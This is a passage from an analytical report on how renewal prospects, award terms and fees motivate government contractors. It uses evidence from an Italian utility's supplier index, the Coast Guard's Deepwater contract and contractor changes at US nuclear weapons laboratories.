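The limit falls by more than half if there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the arrangement will end for a reason the contractor cannot prevent, such as a budget cut, a new government, or an AI project reaching its goal. A buyer can make up for the risk by paying more, but this soon becomes expensive. To deter a temptation of $20 million, the buyer would have to leave the contractor $4.4 million a year better off than elsewhere if *s* is 1, and almost $49 million if *s* is 0.5.

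### Fixed terms, five-year blocks and rolling extensions

These effects make some ways of dividing a long relationship better than others. The comparison below uses the same figures, with *s* equal to 1, and assumes the government never ends a contract early.

When a contract has a single fixed term and no renewal, the government has no extension to withhold. The contractor knows the end date from the start and has no next contract to build a reputation for. Any incentive to work hard must therefore come from the fee or from the contractor's hope of other work.

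With five-year blocks, the length NNSA has moved to for its extensions, the contractor can lose all its later business at each renewal decision. If the government refuses renewal after any breach it has seen, and the blocks could otherwise continue indefinitely, then in the fifth year of a block the contractor will resist a breach that would gain it up to $45 million. In the first year the limit is $29.5 million, because the loss is five years away. If officials have forgotten half of the first-year breaches they saw by the time they decide, the limit falls to $14.8 million.

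Blocks also create a last-period problem whenever the contractor learns early that it won't win renewal. If the government catches a serious breach in the first year and makes clear that it won't forgive it, the contractor will run the site for four more years with no chance of an extension.

A rolling contract, which adds a year for each good year, avoids the cycle because every year counts towards an extension. But the contractor loses very little from one bad year. Suppose the contract starts at five years, has no maximum length and ends only when the contractor has used up all five. After one failure, the contractor has four years left instead of five, but if it earns every extension from then on, it keeps the contract indefinitely and loses no income. The limit reaches $45 million only when one more failure would end the contract. A contractor facing a large temptation therefore has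 reason to cheat until its remaining years have nearly run out.

The same leniency protects an honest contractor from a mistaken rating, which under five-year blocks could make it lose the whole contract. A forfeiture rule like Brookhaven's can partly make up for the rolling contract's weakness by taking away several years at once after a grave failure. For safety, a rolling contract with such a rule seems the best of the three, since a dangerous shortcut does as much harm just after a renewal as just before one. But Brookhaven's limit of three failures brings back a version of the last-period problem, because the contractor still runs the laboratory for two years after the third failure.

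### When a rolling contract reaches its maximum length

Once Brookhaven's contractor has earned all fifteen extensions, its rolling contract becomes a fixed-term one. The contractor then no longer loses time for an ordinary bad year. The Department of Energy can still take back earned years after a grave failure, but that threat weakens as the contractor uses those years up.

If the incumbent can bid for the next contract, it no longer knows that its work will end with the current one. Suppose that a good record gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning another twenty years, and that a breach the government has seen would rule it out. Twenty years at $10 million a year are worth about $79 million in the final year of the old contract, so a 50 per cent chance of winning them is worth $39.5 million. Since the government sees only half of all breaches, the contractor would forgo a gain of up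 to $19.8 million from a breach in a year when it would otherwise have had nothing to lose. The incentive depends on how much good conduct improves the incumbent's chances, so there is none if it would win or lose regardless of its conduct.

The government could also put more fee at risk in the final years, since a fee does not depend on later business. With the same chance of detection, deterring a $20 million temptation would require putting $40 million at risk, more than five times Brookhaven's maximum yearly fee.

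## Evidence from procurement that future business changes performance

The French bus study measured costs, so it could not show whether the hope of more work makes a contractor more careful. A utility in Rome provides better evidence. It recorded whether its contractors' crews wore helmets, put up warning signs and used suitable materials, then announced that these records would help decide who won later contracts.

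### An announcement in Rome

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in the Rome area. It hires private firms to maintain and upgrade its power grid, and spent about $200 million on this work in 2015. It overhauled its inspections in 2007 after some deadly accidents. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) follows the results for almost ten years.

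Acea's engineers used to write a memo after visiting a site. From 16 October 2007 they used a tablet computer and a fixed list of 136 items, marking each one as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect. The list covered everything Acea considered relevant to safety and quality, including the legal status of the workers. A typical visit covered 34 items. Acea chose the sites at random each week and drew the three inspectors at random from a pool of about twelve to limit corruption.

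At first Acea did not tell its suppliers why it had changed the system. On 20 December it announced that it would turn each firm's results from the previous 12 months into a "reputation index" between 0 and 1. Acea had always chosen the lowest price, but in future the highest score would win:

score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × reputation index

The discount is the fraction by which a bid undercuts the reserve price, which Acea published before each auction. Suppliers were then passing about 25 per cent of the items. A firm that stayed at that level would have an index roughly 0.65 below that of a rival passing 90 per cent. To win, it would have to offer a larger discount than its rival, by at least:

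0.25 × 0.65 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.22

That is 22 per cent of the reserve price, about equal to the average winning discount at the time. The index therefore worked like the handicap in Albano and colleagues' model, and the size of the handicap depended on the firm's record.

The new auctions did not begin until mid-2010, because Acea needed more data and had an internal dispute about whether the rule was legal. Until then, it kept awarding contracts by price alone. It held four more meetings with suppliers over 13 months, told each firm its own index and showed them all how the scores were distributed. By the time of the first auction under the new rule, compliance had risen from 25 per cent to more than 80 per cent. It later settled at about 90 per cent and stayed there until the data ended in 2017.

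| Type of item | Before the announcement | After it, before the new auctions | During the new auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Carrying out the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Personnel | 32% | 67% | 91% | 96% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

Two findings suggest that the announcement, and not just the inspections, improved suppliers' performance. A statistical test for sudden changes found one at the announcement, two months after inspections began. The items with the most weight in the index also went from being the most likely to fail before the announcement to the most likely to pass after it. Suppliers reacting only to being watched would have had no reason to favour those items.

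The test had a short comparison period of two months and no group of suppliers that Acea inspected without also promising that the results would count. Telling firms how they compared with others may also have helped. A change in which firms were bidding probably explains little, since essentially all active suppliers improved. Of the 70 firms that had bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, but they left gradually and had bid much like those that stayed.

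The lasting improvement is harder to interpret, because Acea used the new auctions for only about a year. In 2011, after legal doubts and complaints from suppliers, it went back to choosing on price, but let its inspectors suspend a contract if they found major problems. Compliance stayed high. The threat of suspension and the equipment firms had already bought may have helped. The prospect of future business may also still have had some effect. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025) find in *To discriminate or not to discriminate* that under certain conditions a buyer can obtain unverifiable quality even through repeated auctions decided on price.

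The rise between December 2007 and mid-2010 is therefore the best evidence that future business changes performance. During that time the index affected only the firms' chances in later auctions. The contracts contained penalties for poor work, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were too inefficient.

### What the better work cost

Prices fell at first, with winning discounts at Acea rising by 6 to 7 per cent of the reserve price, compared with other Italian utilities, in the months after the announcement. Winning work had become more valuable because only firms with a contract could be inspected and build up an index. Once most firms had a good index, discounts returned to about their earlier level. An earlier version of the study, by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), estimated the eventual price increase at between zero and 9 per cent of the reserve price.

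Discounts rose again when the new auctions began, which is surprising because better work normally costs more. If suppliers differ only in how cheaply they can work, standard auction theory implies that the buyer pays for the extra quality. Andreyanov and colleagues argue that Acea's suppliers also differed in how well they worked. When quality counts, a cheap but careless firm faces stronger competition from a careful, more expensive one and has to bid closer to its costs.

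To test this, they estimated the suppliers' costs from 34 of the new auctions and simulated those auctions as if only price counted. The new rule raised the winner's costs from 71.1 to 71.6 per cent of the reserve price, because the cheapest firm no longer always won. It also cut the winner's profit from 1.8 to 1.6 per cent. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so Acea paid about the same. The suppliers lost about €1,100 of profit per auction, on top of what they had spent on improving their work, which helps to explain why they opposed the rule.

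The prospect of losing even these small profits is enough to deter a contractor from skipping a warning sign, because skipping one saves very little and an inspector can easily see that it is missing.

To estimate the benefits, Andreyanov and colleagues compared blackouts at Acea with those at other utilities. The reform saved each customer about 43 minutes of long blackouts a year, worth €6.6 million in total at the values set by the energy regulator. (They print 43 hours, but their total is correct only for minutes.) Leaks did not improve in Acea's water network, which Acea had left out of the reform.

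The study's estimate of the safety benefit is much weaker, because it relies on a modeled number of accidents avoided. Acea's engineers use a rule of thumb called Heinrich's pyramid, which assumes one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses in safety. The study estimated that the reform prevented about 163,000 lapses a year, which implies between 0.54 and 0.82 fewer fatal accidents. Multiplying by four workers per site and €1.62 million per life gives a benefit of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year.

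That amounts to saving two or three lives a year. But the researchers searched local newspapers and found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. The newspapers may have missed some deaths, and part of that period came after the reform, but the estimate still looks far too high. If each accident would have killed one worker instead of four, the benefit falls to between €0.9 million and €1.3 million.

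The paper's worst-case estimate of the cost assumes that the reform caused the whole drop in the average winning discount, from 21.7 per cent before the announcement to 11.9 per cent in 2010. On that assumption, the reform cost Acea €2.18 million a year on 43 contracts averaging €516,100 (€2.4 million in the 2016 version). If each accident caused one death, the safety benefit would therefore be less than the worst-case cost. The reform still looks worthwhile, because the saving from fewer blackouts is about three times that cost.

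### Why the suppliers responded

Acea could check most of what it wanted by visual inspection. Its inspectors judged whether a crew had its helmets and signs, which is less open to dispute than a grade for "business relations". Using pass-or-fail marks and choosing inspectors at random also made it harder to favour a friend or punish an enemy.

Acea made 8,974 inspections of 634 contracts, or about 18 a week and 14 per contract. A firm that cut corners might go undetected in one inspection, but probably not in all of them. Because the index covered only the last 12 months, a firm with a poor record could repair it within a year, so it always had a reason to improve.

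Suppliers also had frequent chances to win another contract. Between the announcement and the first auction under the new rule, Acea held 138 auctions, almost five a month, with about 11 bidders in each. Losing a few auctions would hurt a supplier, but Acea could easily do without any one firm. A weapons laboratory does not have frequent competitions or many bidders.

Firms put more effort into the items that counted most, but Decarolis and colleagues found no sign that they neglected work Acea did not score. Delays and cost overruns, which Acea had left out of the index, did not get worse. Acea's engineers believed the scored items covered everything important about safety and quality, which is plausible for digging up cables and replacing transformers.

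Only Acea used the index, so a firm with a bad record could still work for other utilities. Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, in *Should I Share or Should I Not?*, consider public buyers that share blacklists of poor contractors. A firm on a shared list loses access to every agency that uses it, which is a heavier punishment than exclusion by one agency.

### Separating the future from the past

Companies that have worked together for years often do better work for each other. They may be protecting future business, or they may simply have learned how the other side operates. One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at long-time partners who expect little future work together.

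*Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013) studies auctions held by the California Department of Transportation. A company bidding to build a highway relies on subcontractors, and its agreements with them don't cover every situation. Once work has begun, a subcontractor that is hard to replace may demand more money. A good relationship reduces that risk, so the main contractor can bid less.

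Gil and Marion found that past ties between companies were associated with lower bids, but that the link disappeared when and where little future work was expected. Companies would keep their experience from earlier projects even if the state planned fewer new ones, so the result suggests that the prospect of future business explains much of the link. The test is indirect, because companies may bid differently in a slump for other reasons. The study also measured prices rather than road quality, and the relationships were between private companies, not with a public buyer.

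Kenyan rose exporters sell to regular foreign buyers at agreed prices, and no court effectively enforces the agreements. When roses fetch more on the open market, an exporter can gain immediately by selling there and letting its regular buyer down. In a 2010 draft of their study, Macchiavello and Morjaria used this temptation to measure what a relationship is worth. If an exporter could make an extra $5,000 on the open market and still delivers to its regular buyer, the condition for resisting temptation implies that the relationship's continuation value is at least $5,000.

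An outbreak of ethnic violence then cut the exporters' supply without warning, so they had to choose which buyers to disappoint. The published version, *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria 2015), reports that relationships became more valuable with age, but that deliveries during the crisis were most reliable in relationships of middling age. A new relationship may not have been worth much sacrifice. In an old one, the buyer already had a firm opinion of the exporter, so one missed delivery would do less damage. If that explanation is right, a contractor that has run the same site for decades may have more business to lose than a newcomer but less need to prove itself.

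Banerjee and Duflo's 2000 study of the Indian software industry is less direct evidence of the effect of future business. As Decarolis and colleagues summarise it, firms with better reputations were more likely to be paid for their time and materials instead of a fixed price. In most cases they also paid a smaller share of cost overruns, and their projects overran less. Customers apparently trusted firms with good records to work on terms similar to cost reimbursement. The firms may have behaved well to protect their reputations, or earned them by being better at the work.

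A more recent study, Malatesta and Cheema's *Dual Anchors in the Shadow of the Future*, found that a long relationship can work against the buyer. It examined 430 contracts that the state of Indiana signed with law firms between 2005 and 2021, fewer than 5 per cent of which were open to competition. The more contracts a firm had already held with an agency, the more likely it was to get a higher hourly rate when a contract was amended.

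Some of the contracts included a clause stating that the agency expected to renew them. The clause didn't oblige the agency to do so, and the state could end any contract at any time, so Malatesta and Cheema treat the clause as a sign of future business. The table gives their estimates of how often rates would rise.

| Earlier contracts with the agency | Chance of a higher rate without the clause | Chance with the clause |
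|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.7% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 81.5% | 61.8% |
| 15 | 89.0% | 60.7% |
| 20 | 91.0% | 53.7% |

This fits the idea that law firms restrain their prices when they expect to be hired again. But the clause also stated an intention to renew "under the same terms and conditions", which made it awkward to ask for a higher rate whether or not the firm expected more work. Agencies chose which contracts had the clause, and may have used it with firms that were easier to deal with. The effect was not statistically significant in three of Malatesta and Cheema's six models. The study is about price, so it provides no evidence that the law firms gave better advice.

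### The Coast Guard extends a troubled contract

The contract for the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, the largest purchase in the agency's history, included award terms. Congressional Research Service (2007) lists 91 new cutters, 124 small craft and 244 new or converted aircraft among the programme's planned deliveries. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to select and deliver the equipment. The base period was five years, and the contractor could earn up to five award terms of as much as 60 months each.

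The Coast Guard soon had trouble judging the contractor's work. GAO's *Coast Guard's Deepwater Program Needs Increased Attention to Management and Contractor Oversight* (2004) found documented problems with schedule, performance, cost control and administration in the first year. The Coast Guard nevertheless rated the contractor 87 per cent, in the "very good" range, and paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million award fee. The scores left out comments from the specialist who monitored the design and delivery of ships.

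The programme was supposed to make the fleet more effective, keep the total cost of ownership down and satisfy the equipment's users. The Coast Guard needed to know how well the contractor was meeting these goals before deciding on an extension, but GAO found that the Coast Guard had not begun to measure this. Officials also told GAO, and the contractor presumably knew, that ending the contract would mean revising the whole strategy, because the contractor had proposed the specific ships and aircraft.

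GAO's *Challenges Affecting Deepwater Asset Deployment and Management and Efforts to Address Them* (2007) describes the serious problems the ships then had. The Coast Guard had planned to convert 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, but it stopped in June 2005 after eight conversions because hulls were buckling. In February 2006 it also suspended design work on a new patrol boat because of doubts about its weight and power.

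Three months later the Coast Guard announced a 43-month award term, from June 2007 to January 2011, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Announces Deepwater Award Term Decision* (2006). Washington Technology's *Coast Guard signals all clear for new Deepwater deal* (2007) reports that the Coast Guard had reduced the term after reviewing the contractor's performance. The contractor therefore kept almost three-quarters of a possible 60 months.

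The decision looked less strange at the time than it does now. Some of the equipment was on schedule, including small boats carried by the cutters, and the trade publication Defense Industry Daily notes that GAO had issued a positive follow-up report in April 2006. But the Coast Guard decided a year before the extension was due to start, and the news got worse during that year. In November 2006 it withdrew all eight converted boats from service because of operational and safety concerns, and the following April it made the withdrawal permanent.

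By then the Coast Guard was taking work away from the contractor. In March 2007 it moved the purchase of one type of patrol boat to its own staff so that other companies could compete for it, and it planned to take over the lead role in the programme. It still signed the extension that June, though Marine Link's *Coast Guard Extends Deepwater Contract* (2007) reports that the deal did not guarantee the contractor any new orders. The Coast Guard later said it would end the relationship altogether, according to Geoff Fein of Defense Daily.

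The Deepwater contractor had an award fee, an award term and a large amount of future work at stake, but together these did not prevent the failures. In the condition for resisting temptation, the chance that the Coast Guard would see a breach was low because it had no good measures, and the chance that it would act was low because it did not believe it could replace the contractor. Its threat became more credible only when it had found other ways to buy its boats.

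Some of the failures may have come from error or poor oversight rather than temptation. A contractor that badly wants an extension can still design a weak hull by mistake. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general blamed the flaws in one class of cutter on the Coast Guard's failure to use its authority over the design.

### When failures are rare

Acea's inspectors could learn a lot from one visit because they checked 34 items. A firm that complied 90 per cent of the time would pass about 31 of them, and a firm that complied 25 per cent of the time would pass eight or nine. A rose buyer knows even sooner whether its flowers have arrived. Serious accidents at a laboratory are far too rare to be as informative.

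Suppose that a careful laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. The careful laboratory will get through a five-year contract without an accident 77 per cent of the time, and the careless one 59 per cent. An official who at first thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees it go five years without an accident, should put the chance that it is careful at only 57 per cent.

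Dismissing the contractor after every accident would not solve the problem. If the contractor gains $10 million a year from staying and the discount factor is 0.9, the formula that allows for mistaken dismissals gives the largest temptation it will resist:

0.05 × 0.9 × $10 million ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ $3.1 million

The limit was $45 million when the buyer saw half of all breaches directly and never dismissed a contractor by mistake. In this case, carelessness raises the chance of dismissal by only 5 percentage points, and even a careful contractor would lose its contract about once every 20 years.

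Acea avoided this difficulty by scoring precautions instead of deaths. A buyer can do the same for rare failures if it knows which precautions prevent them and can see whether the contractor takes them. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory tested its alarms on time, or whether an AI developer ran every test it had promised. The results from Rome suggest that a contractor facing frequent checks and real competition would take such precautions to win more work.

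The procurement evidence is much weaker for lapses that leave an inspector nothing to find, such as a near miss that nobody reports. For these, officials have to rely on their general impression of the contractor, as the Coast Guard did when it rated Deepwater's first year "very good".

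## Extensions granted, withheld and revoked at the US nuclear laboratories

The University of California ran Los Alamos National Laboratory, the oldest US nuclear weapons laboratory, on its own for about 60 years. In the mid-2000s the Department of Energy decided it wanted a for-profit company to run the lab instead, hoping to improve safety and management, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. The new contractor, Los Alamos National Security, was a joint venture of the university and three companies, Bechtel, BWXT and URS. Its 2006 contract had a base period of seven years, and the company could earn up to 13 more.

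### How the Los Alamos contractor lost its contract

On 14 February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store elsewhere in New Mexico. A subcontractor had packed it badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* reports that 21 workers received low doses of radiation. The store did not take waste again until 2017. GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) estimates the recovery's cost to taxpayers at more than $600 million.

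The contractor could have earned $63.4 million in fee that year but received about $6.25 million. NNSA rated it unsatisfactory for operations, very good on both of its mission goals, and satisfactory overall. By GAO's figures, those ratings would have left it with about $41.6 million. NNSA then found a "first-degree performance failure" and took away another $35.3 million, all the award fee the company had earned and most of its fixed fee. The remaining $6.25 million was fixed fee for work the laboratory had done for other federal agencies, which NNSA officials said they could not revoke.

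The poor ratings cost the contractor about $22 million, and the separate penalty cost it considerably more. Under NNSA's usual scoring alone, the company would have kept almost two-thirds of its possible fee in a year when its waste had shut down the country's only store of this kind.

The contractor also lost a year of award term it had already earned. Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015) reports that this moved the end of the contract to 1 October 2017. Watchdog groups welcomed the sanctions and were surprised by their size. James Conca, a scientific adviser on nuclear waste, told the Los Angeles Times that one person had made a terrible mistake and that taking the laboratory's profit would fix nothing.

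The contractor's performance improved the following year, but not enough to earn another year on its contract. *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year* (Tabirian, 2016) describes an explosion at an electrical substation in May 2015 that left an employee in critical condition. The contractor needed a rating better than satisfactory on each of six objectives and achieved it on five. On the sixth, operations, it scored 49 per cent, up from zero the year before but short of the 51 per cent it needed.

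NNSA officials told GAO that this was the fourth time the contractor had failed to earn an award term, counting the year NNSA had taken back. Under the contract, a fourth failure meant the company could earn no more award terms, and NNSA decided to hold a new competition. The company kept the earned years it had been working under since its base period ended in 2013.

The contractor lost the contract because it had to pass every objective to earn an extension, and it failed on operations, the category that covered the accidents. Its scientific and weapons work had gone well, and NNSA's overall rating for 2015 was good, so it would probably have earned the extension if NNSA had averaged the ratings.

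The company lost far more from the end of the contract than from any fee cut. NNSA estimated that the remaining seven years of possible award term would have brought in about $17 billion of work and up to $500 million in fee. If that fee had been paid in equal yearly amounts from October 2017, it would have been worth about $320 million at the end of 2015, at the 8 per cent discount rate used for Brookhaven, compared with the $57 million in fee the company lost in 2014. The $320 million is an upper limit because the company would have had to earn every extension and the whole fee each year, which its record made unlikely.

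The contract put a large fee at risk, let the contractor earn additional years, and set a minimum score for operations. A public buyer might hope to combine these incentives. They had been in place for years and did not prevent the accident, though they may have prevented others, which would leave no record. But a subcontractor packing a drum was far removed, organizationally, from the executives who stood to lose the contract.

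### The partners who came back

NNSA was not ready to replace the contractor in 2017, so it extended the contract by a year to finish the competition. This gave the contractor back as much time as it had lost for the accident. The contractor ran the laboratory for almost three years after learning it would earn no more extensions.

The last-period problem should appear in that situation, but in GAO's table of fees the contractor's fiscal 2016 performance falls in the "very good" range. One year's rating is weak evidence, and the partners also had a reason to keep up standards because three of the four were about to bid for the next contract. The university joined a new team, Bechtel bid with Purdue University, and BWXT bid with the engineering firm Jacobs.

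In June 2018 NNSA chose Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a research organisation, to run Los Alamos. Exchange Monitor reports that four teams had submitted proposals, so replacing the contractor was possible. The University of Texas approved spending about $4.5 million on its bid. NNSA's draft terms had offered a fee of up to $30 million a year, which the agency raised to $50 million after industry complained. As the theory of repeat dealing would suggest, NNSA had to make the contract more valuable before companies would compete for it.

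The University of California was therefore a partner in both the ousted company and its successor. BWXT also came back, under a separate contract to clean up old nuclear waste. The Department of Energy took this work out of the laboratory's contract after the accident and awarded it to a joint venture that includes BWXT. The new contract was worth nearly $1.4 billion over ten years.

Bechtel lost at Los Alamos but kept its business at other sites. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a list dated 7 July 2026, shows a Bechtel subsidiary as the sole owner of the company that now operates the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the drum burst. That company won the contract in 2022. The list also shows Bechtel, the University of California and Babcock & Wilcox, from which BWXT takes its name, as partners at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

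There are defensible reasons for this. A university with decades of experience in weapons science may be hard to replace, and NNSA may have blamed the accident on the venture's management rather than on all its members. But a partner that expects to return has less to fear from dismissal than the size of the lost contract suggests. When Los Alamos National Security lost the one laboratory it existed to run, the organisations behind it still had their reputations, their staff and the chance to bid again.

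### Replacing the operator at Y-12 and Pantex

Y-12 in Tennessee processes uranium for nuclear weapons, and Pantex in Texas is the main centre for servicing them. NNSA put both plants under one contract to save on administration, and Consolidated Nuclear Security, a venture led by Bechtel, took over in 2014. *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites* (Leone, 2022) reports that NNSA decided in 2020 to replace the company. Its reasons included failings in cyber security and in criticality safety, which means preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. NNSA expected the company to leave by the end of September 2021.

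The competition took longer than that. In November 2021 NNSA chose a joint venture of Fluor and Amentum for a contract worth up to $28 billion over ten years. The losing teams, one led by Bechtel, protested to GAO the next month, alleging a conflict of interest involving a former NNSA employee who had joined one of the winner's subcontractors. After an internal review through winter and spring, NNSA cancelled the award in May 2022 to protect "the integrity of the procurement process".

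NNSA then gave the incumbent its third extension since the competition began. It covered at least two years at both plants, with an option for a third year and two more one-year options at Y-12. Leone observed that the company might end up better off than if NNSA had never tried to replace it. The options in its old contract ran only into fiscal 2024.

The company eventually left Pantex. NNSA separated the two plants again and in June 2024 awarded Pantex to a new venture, PanTeXas Deterrence, which took over that November. One member of the new venture, SOC, is also a partner in the old company, according to the Department of Energy's list. The old company still manages Y-12 under a contract that now runs to September 2027, six years after NNSA had wanted it out.

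Its ratings have meanwhile improved. NNSA's *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) rates its work at Y-12 in fiscal 2025 as excellent and awards it 92 per cent of the available award fee. The company earned an average of 67 per cent in 2015 and 2016, the years for which GAO's data cover the combined contract. The report says that the criticality safety programme met expectations and that measures of worker safety met or exceeded their targets. But it also finds the company's own checks on criticality safety too shallow to show whether the programme works, and calls a backlog in fire protection unacceptably high.

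The company may have improved because NNSA tried to replace it. It has known for years that NNSA intends to hold another competition for Y-12, with an award planned for 2027, which gives it a reason to build a good record. It may also have learned the job, or benefited from running one plant instead of two. The excellent rating rests heavily on weapons work that it finished ahead of schedule. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

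### How credible was the threat?

Much of the old operator also remained at Fermilab after the laboratory changed contractors in January 2025. The University of Chicago and the Universities Research Association, a consortium of universities, own the new company, Fermi Forward Discovery Group, and owned its predecessor, Fermi Research Alliance. A new contract can bring in new managers and new terms, such as Fermilab's stricter award-term clause, without much loss to the owners.

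| Site | When the agency moved to replace the contractor | What happened | Partners in both the old and the new company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | December 2015 | New company in November 2018 | University of California |
| Pantex | 2020 | New company in November 2024 | SOC |
| Y-12 | 2020 | Old company still in place, with a contract to September 2027 | None so far |
| Fermilab | New contract signed in September 2024 | New company in January 2025 | University of Chicago, Universities Research Association |

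The threat of replacement was real for the company that held the contract, but it was slow and weak for the organisations that owned it. Both weaknesses matter in the condition for resisting temptation. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a strict buyer, the contractor resists a temptation of up to $45 million if it has to leave by the following year. If it stays for another three years first, the limit becomes:

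$45 million × 0.9³ ≈ $32.8 million

With a delay of seven years, as at Y-12, the limit falls to $21.5 million. If the owner of a contractor dismissed after three years has an even chance of belonging to the winning team and earning as much there, its expected loss halves, and the limit falls from $32.8 million to $16.4 million.

Senior managers may have had more to lose than the owners. A laboratory director whose company loses the contract may lose their job even if the university behind the company wins the next contract. The threat of losing the contract is therefore probably stronger than the owners' income alone suggests, at least for people who can influence safety.

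How NNSA made each decision may also have affected how contractors saw the threat. The Los Alamos contract had specified for years how many failures would end the award terms, whereas at Y-12 NNSA used its discretion not to keep the incumbent. To replace either contractor, NNSA then had to run a competition well, and at Y-12 it did not. A protest or a conflict of interest can keep a contractor in place for years even if officials rate it poorly.

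### How often contractors earned their extensions

GAO reviewed all the Department of Energy's laboratories and plants with award-term clauses. Between 2006 and 2016, their contractors earned 76 of the 83 years of extension they could have earned, or 92 per cent, though Los Alamos was an exception.

| Contractor at | Years it could earn | Years it earned |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 8 | 5 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 8 | 7 |
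| Nevada National Security Site | 5 | 5 |
| Sandia National Laboratories | 3 | 3 |
| Seven civilian science laboratories | 59 | 56 |
| All sites | 83 | 76 |

Three of the seven failures occurred at Los Alamos, two at Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, and one each at Livermore and Fermilab. The Los Alamos contractor's five earned years include the one that NNSA later took back. Los Alamos was the only laboratory where failures under the clause ended the contract.

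Brookhaven's record has continued in the same way. The base term ended in January 2020 and the Department's list now gives an end date of January 2030, so the contractor has earned ten extensions. It had received 11 yearly evaluations by September 2025. It may have failed to earn an extension in one of those years, or the list may be out of date, as it is for some other laboratories.

Fees followed the same pattern. Contractors received fees equivalent to a rating of excellent or very good in 94 per cent of 239 annual evaluations, and the median contractor earned 94 per cent of its available award and incentive fee. At 17 of 24 sites, no contractor's fee fell below the equivalent of very good in any year.

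High success rates can mean that contractors worked hard to win the extension, but they can equally mean that officials set a low standard or were reluctant to fail anyone. A success rate of 92 per cent is also far above the 50 per cent at which renewal works best in the model by Dalen, Moen and Riis. Many contractors were probably so far above the standard that somewhat better or worse work would not have changed the result.

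Contractors most often did badly on safety. Of the 28 ratings below very good that NNSA gave for individual goals from 2013 to 2016, 22 were for administrative goals, the group that includes safety and security. Good technical work usually made up for these low ratings. After trespassers broke into Y-12 in 2012, NNSA rated the site's contractor satisfactory for operations in that year and the next, but good overall, and paid it more than half of its award fee.

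At the science laboratories, a contractor earns no extra fee for an operations score above B+. Officials told GAO that they wanted contractors to spend any savings on research rather than on improving administrative systems that already met expectations. At Brookhaven, the overall operations score needed for an extension is also equivalent to a B+. A contractor that has reached this level therefore does not earn a higher fee or improve its chance of an extension by making the laboratory safer.

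For serious failures, most of the Department's offices deducted fee separately from the annual rating. The deductions ranged from $10,000 for an accident with a lift to the $35.3 million at Los Alamos, but most were under $1 million and no more than a tenth of the fee earned. At the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the death of a subcontractor's worker cost the contractor $3.2 million, or 40 per cent of its award fee. With deductions, an office could match the penalty to the event much more closely than by withholding a whole year of contract time.

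Several officials and contractors nevertheless told GAO that an award term was perhaps the most valuable incentive, because an extra year brings in much more revenue than a fee does. Most of that revenue only covers costs, but their view is still useful evidence of what companies care about, since an executive may be judged on the size of the business as well as its profit.

Contractors rarely received very low fees. GAO identified three cases, and in each the contractor's rating was back to at least good the next year. In 2008, inspectors found serious weaknesses in Livermore's guard force and its protection of classified material, and the contractor received half of its award fee. The other two cases were Los Alamos and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in 2014. The loss of fee might explain the recoveries, but a year that follows an exceptionally bad one is likely to be better anyway.

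The Department also replaced the single five-year option in the waste plant contract with five one-year options, so that it could reconsider the contractor every year. NNSA later moved in the opposite direction.

### The case against frequent competition

A team of NNSA executives and federal purchasing officials reviewed how the agency worked with its contractors. Their report, *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), drew on more than 250 interviews, mostly with senior leaders and experts on both sides. The team concluded that award fee did not motivate the vast majority of the workforce or even the top managers of the laboratories and plants. Interviewees also said the fee damaged relations between federal and contractor staff.

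The report contains some evidence that the fee did motivate the parent companies. One of its complaints is that the wish to score well often set a laboratory's leaders at odds with their parent companies' boards, which would be unlikely if the boards didn't care about the fee. The purchasing office also credited award fees with a dramatic increase in the number of companies bidding, which makes it easier to replace a contractor.

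Barela and colleagues recommended that NNSA stop using award fees in these contracts, or keep them only for a few tangible priorities. They suggested considering performance-based extensions as an alternative reward. They also wanted every contract to have a five-year base period, followed by performance-based extensions of five years each instead of one or two years.

They mainly argued that short extensions made people expect a new competition. To them, NNSA seemed to hold competitions by default, "without regard to contractor performance". If contractors believed this, the prospect of an extension gave them little reason to do better work, because NNSA might drop them even if they performed well.

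Competitions also disrupted the sites, starting before any contractor lost its contract. Interviewees said a competition occupied a site's leaders for about two years, one before the decision and one during the handover. Between 70 and 120 people at each site could lose their jobs, because senior managers had to leave with the contractor or compete for their own positions. Staff just below that level turned down promotions to avoid the same risk, especially after the fourth year of a five-year base period. A site could therefore be short of experienced managers just when it had to convince NNSA to keep its contractor.

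The people who supplied this evidence had an interest in the answer. Many of the contractors' leaders could lose their jobs in a competition, and federal staff would have to run it and work through the handover. The summary of the method mentions no interviews with losing bidders, the obvious people to ask about the benefits of more competition. The report also describes most of its findings with phrases such as "nearly unanimous", without giving the number of people asked each question or the number who disagreed.

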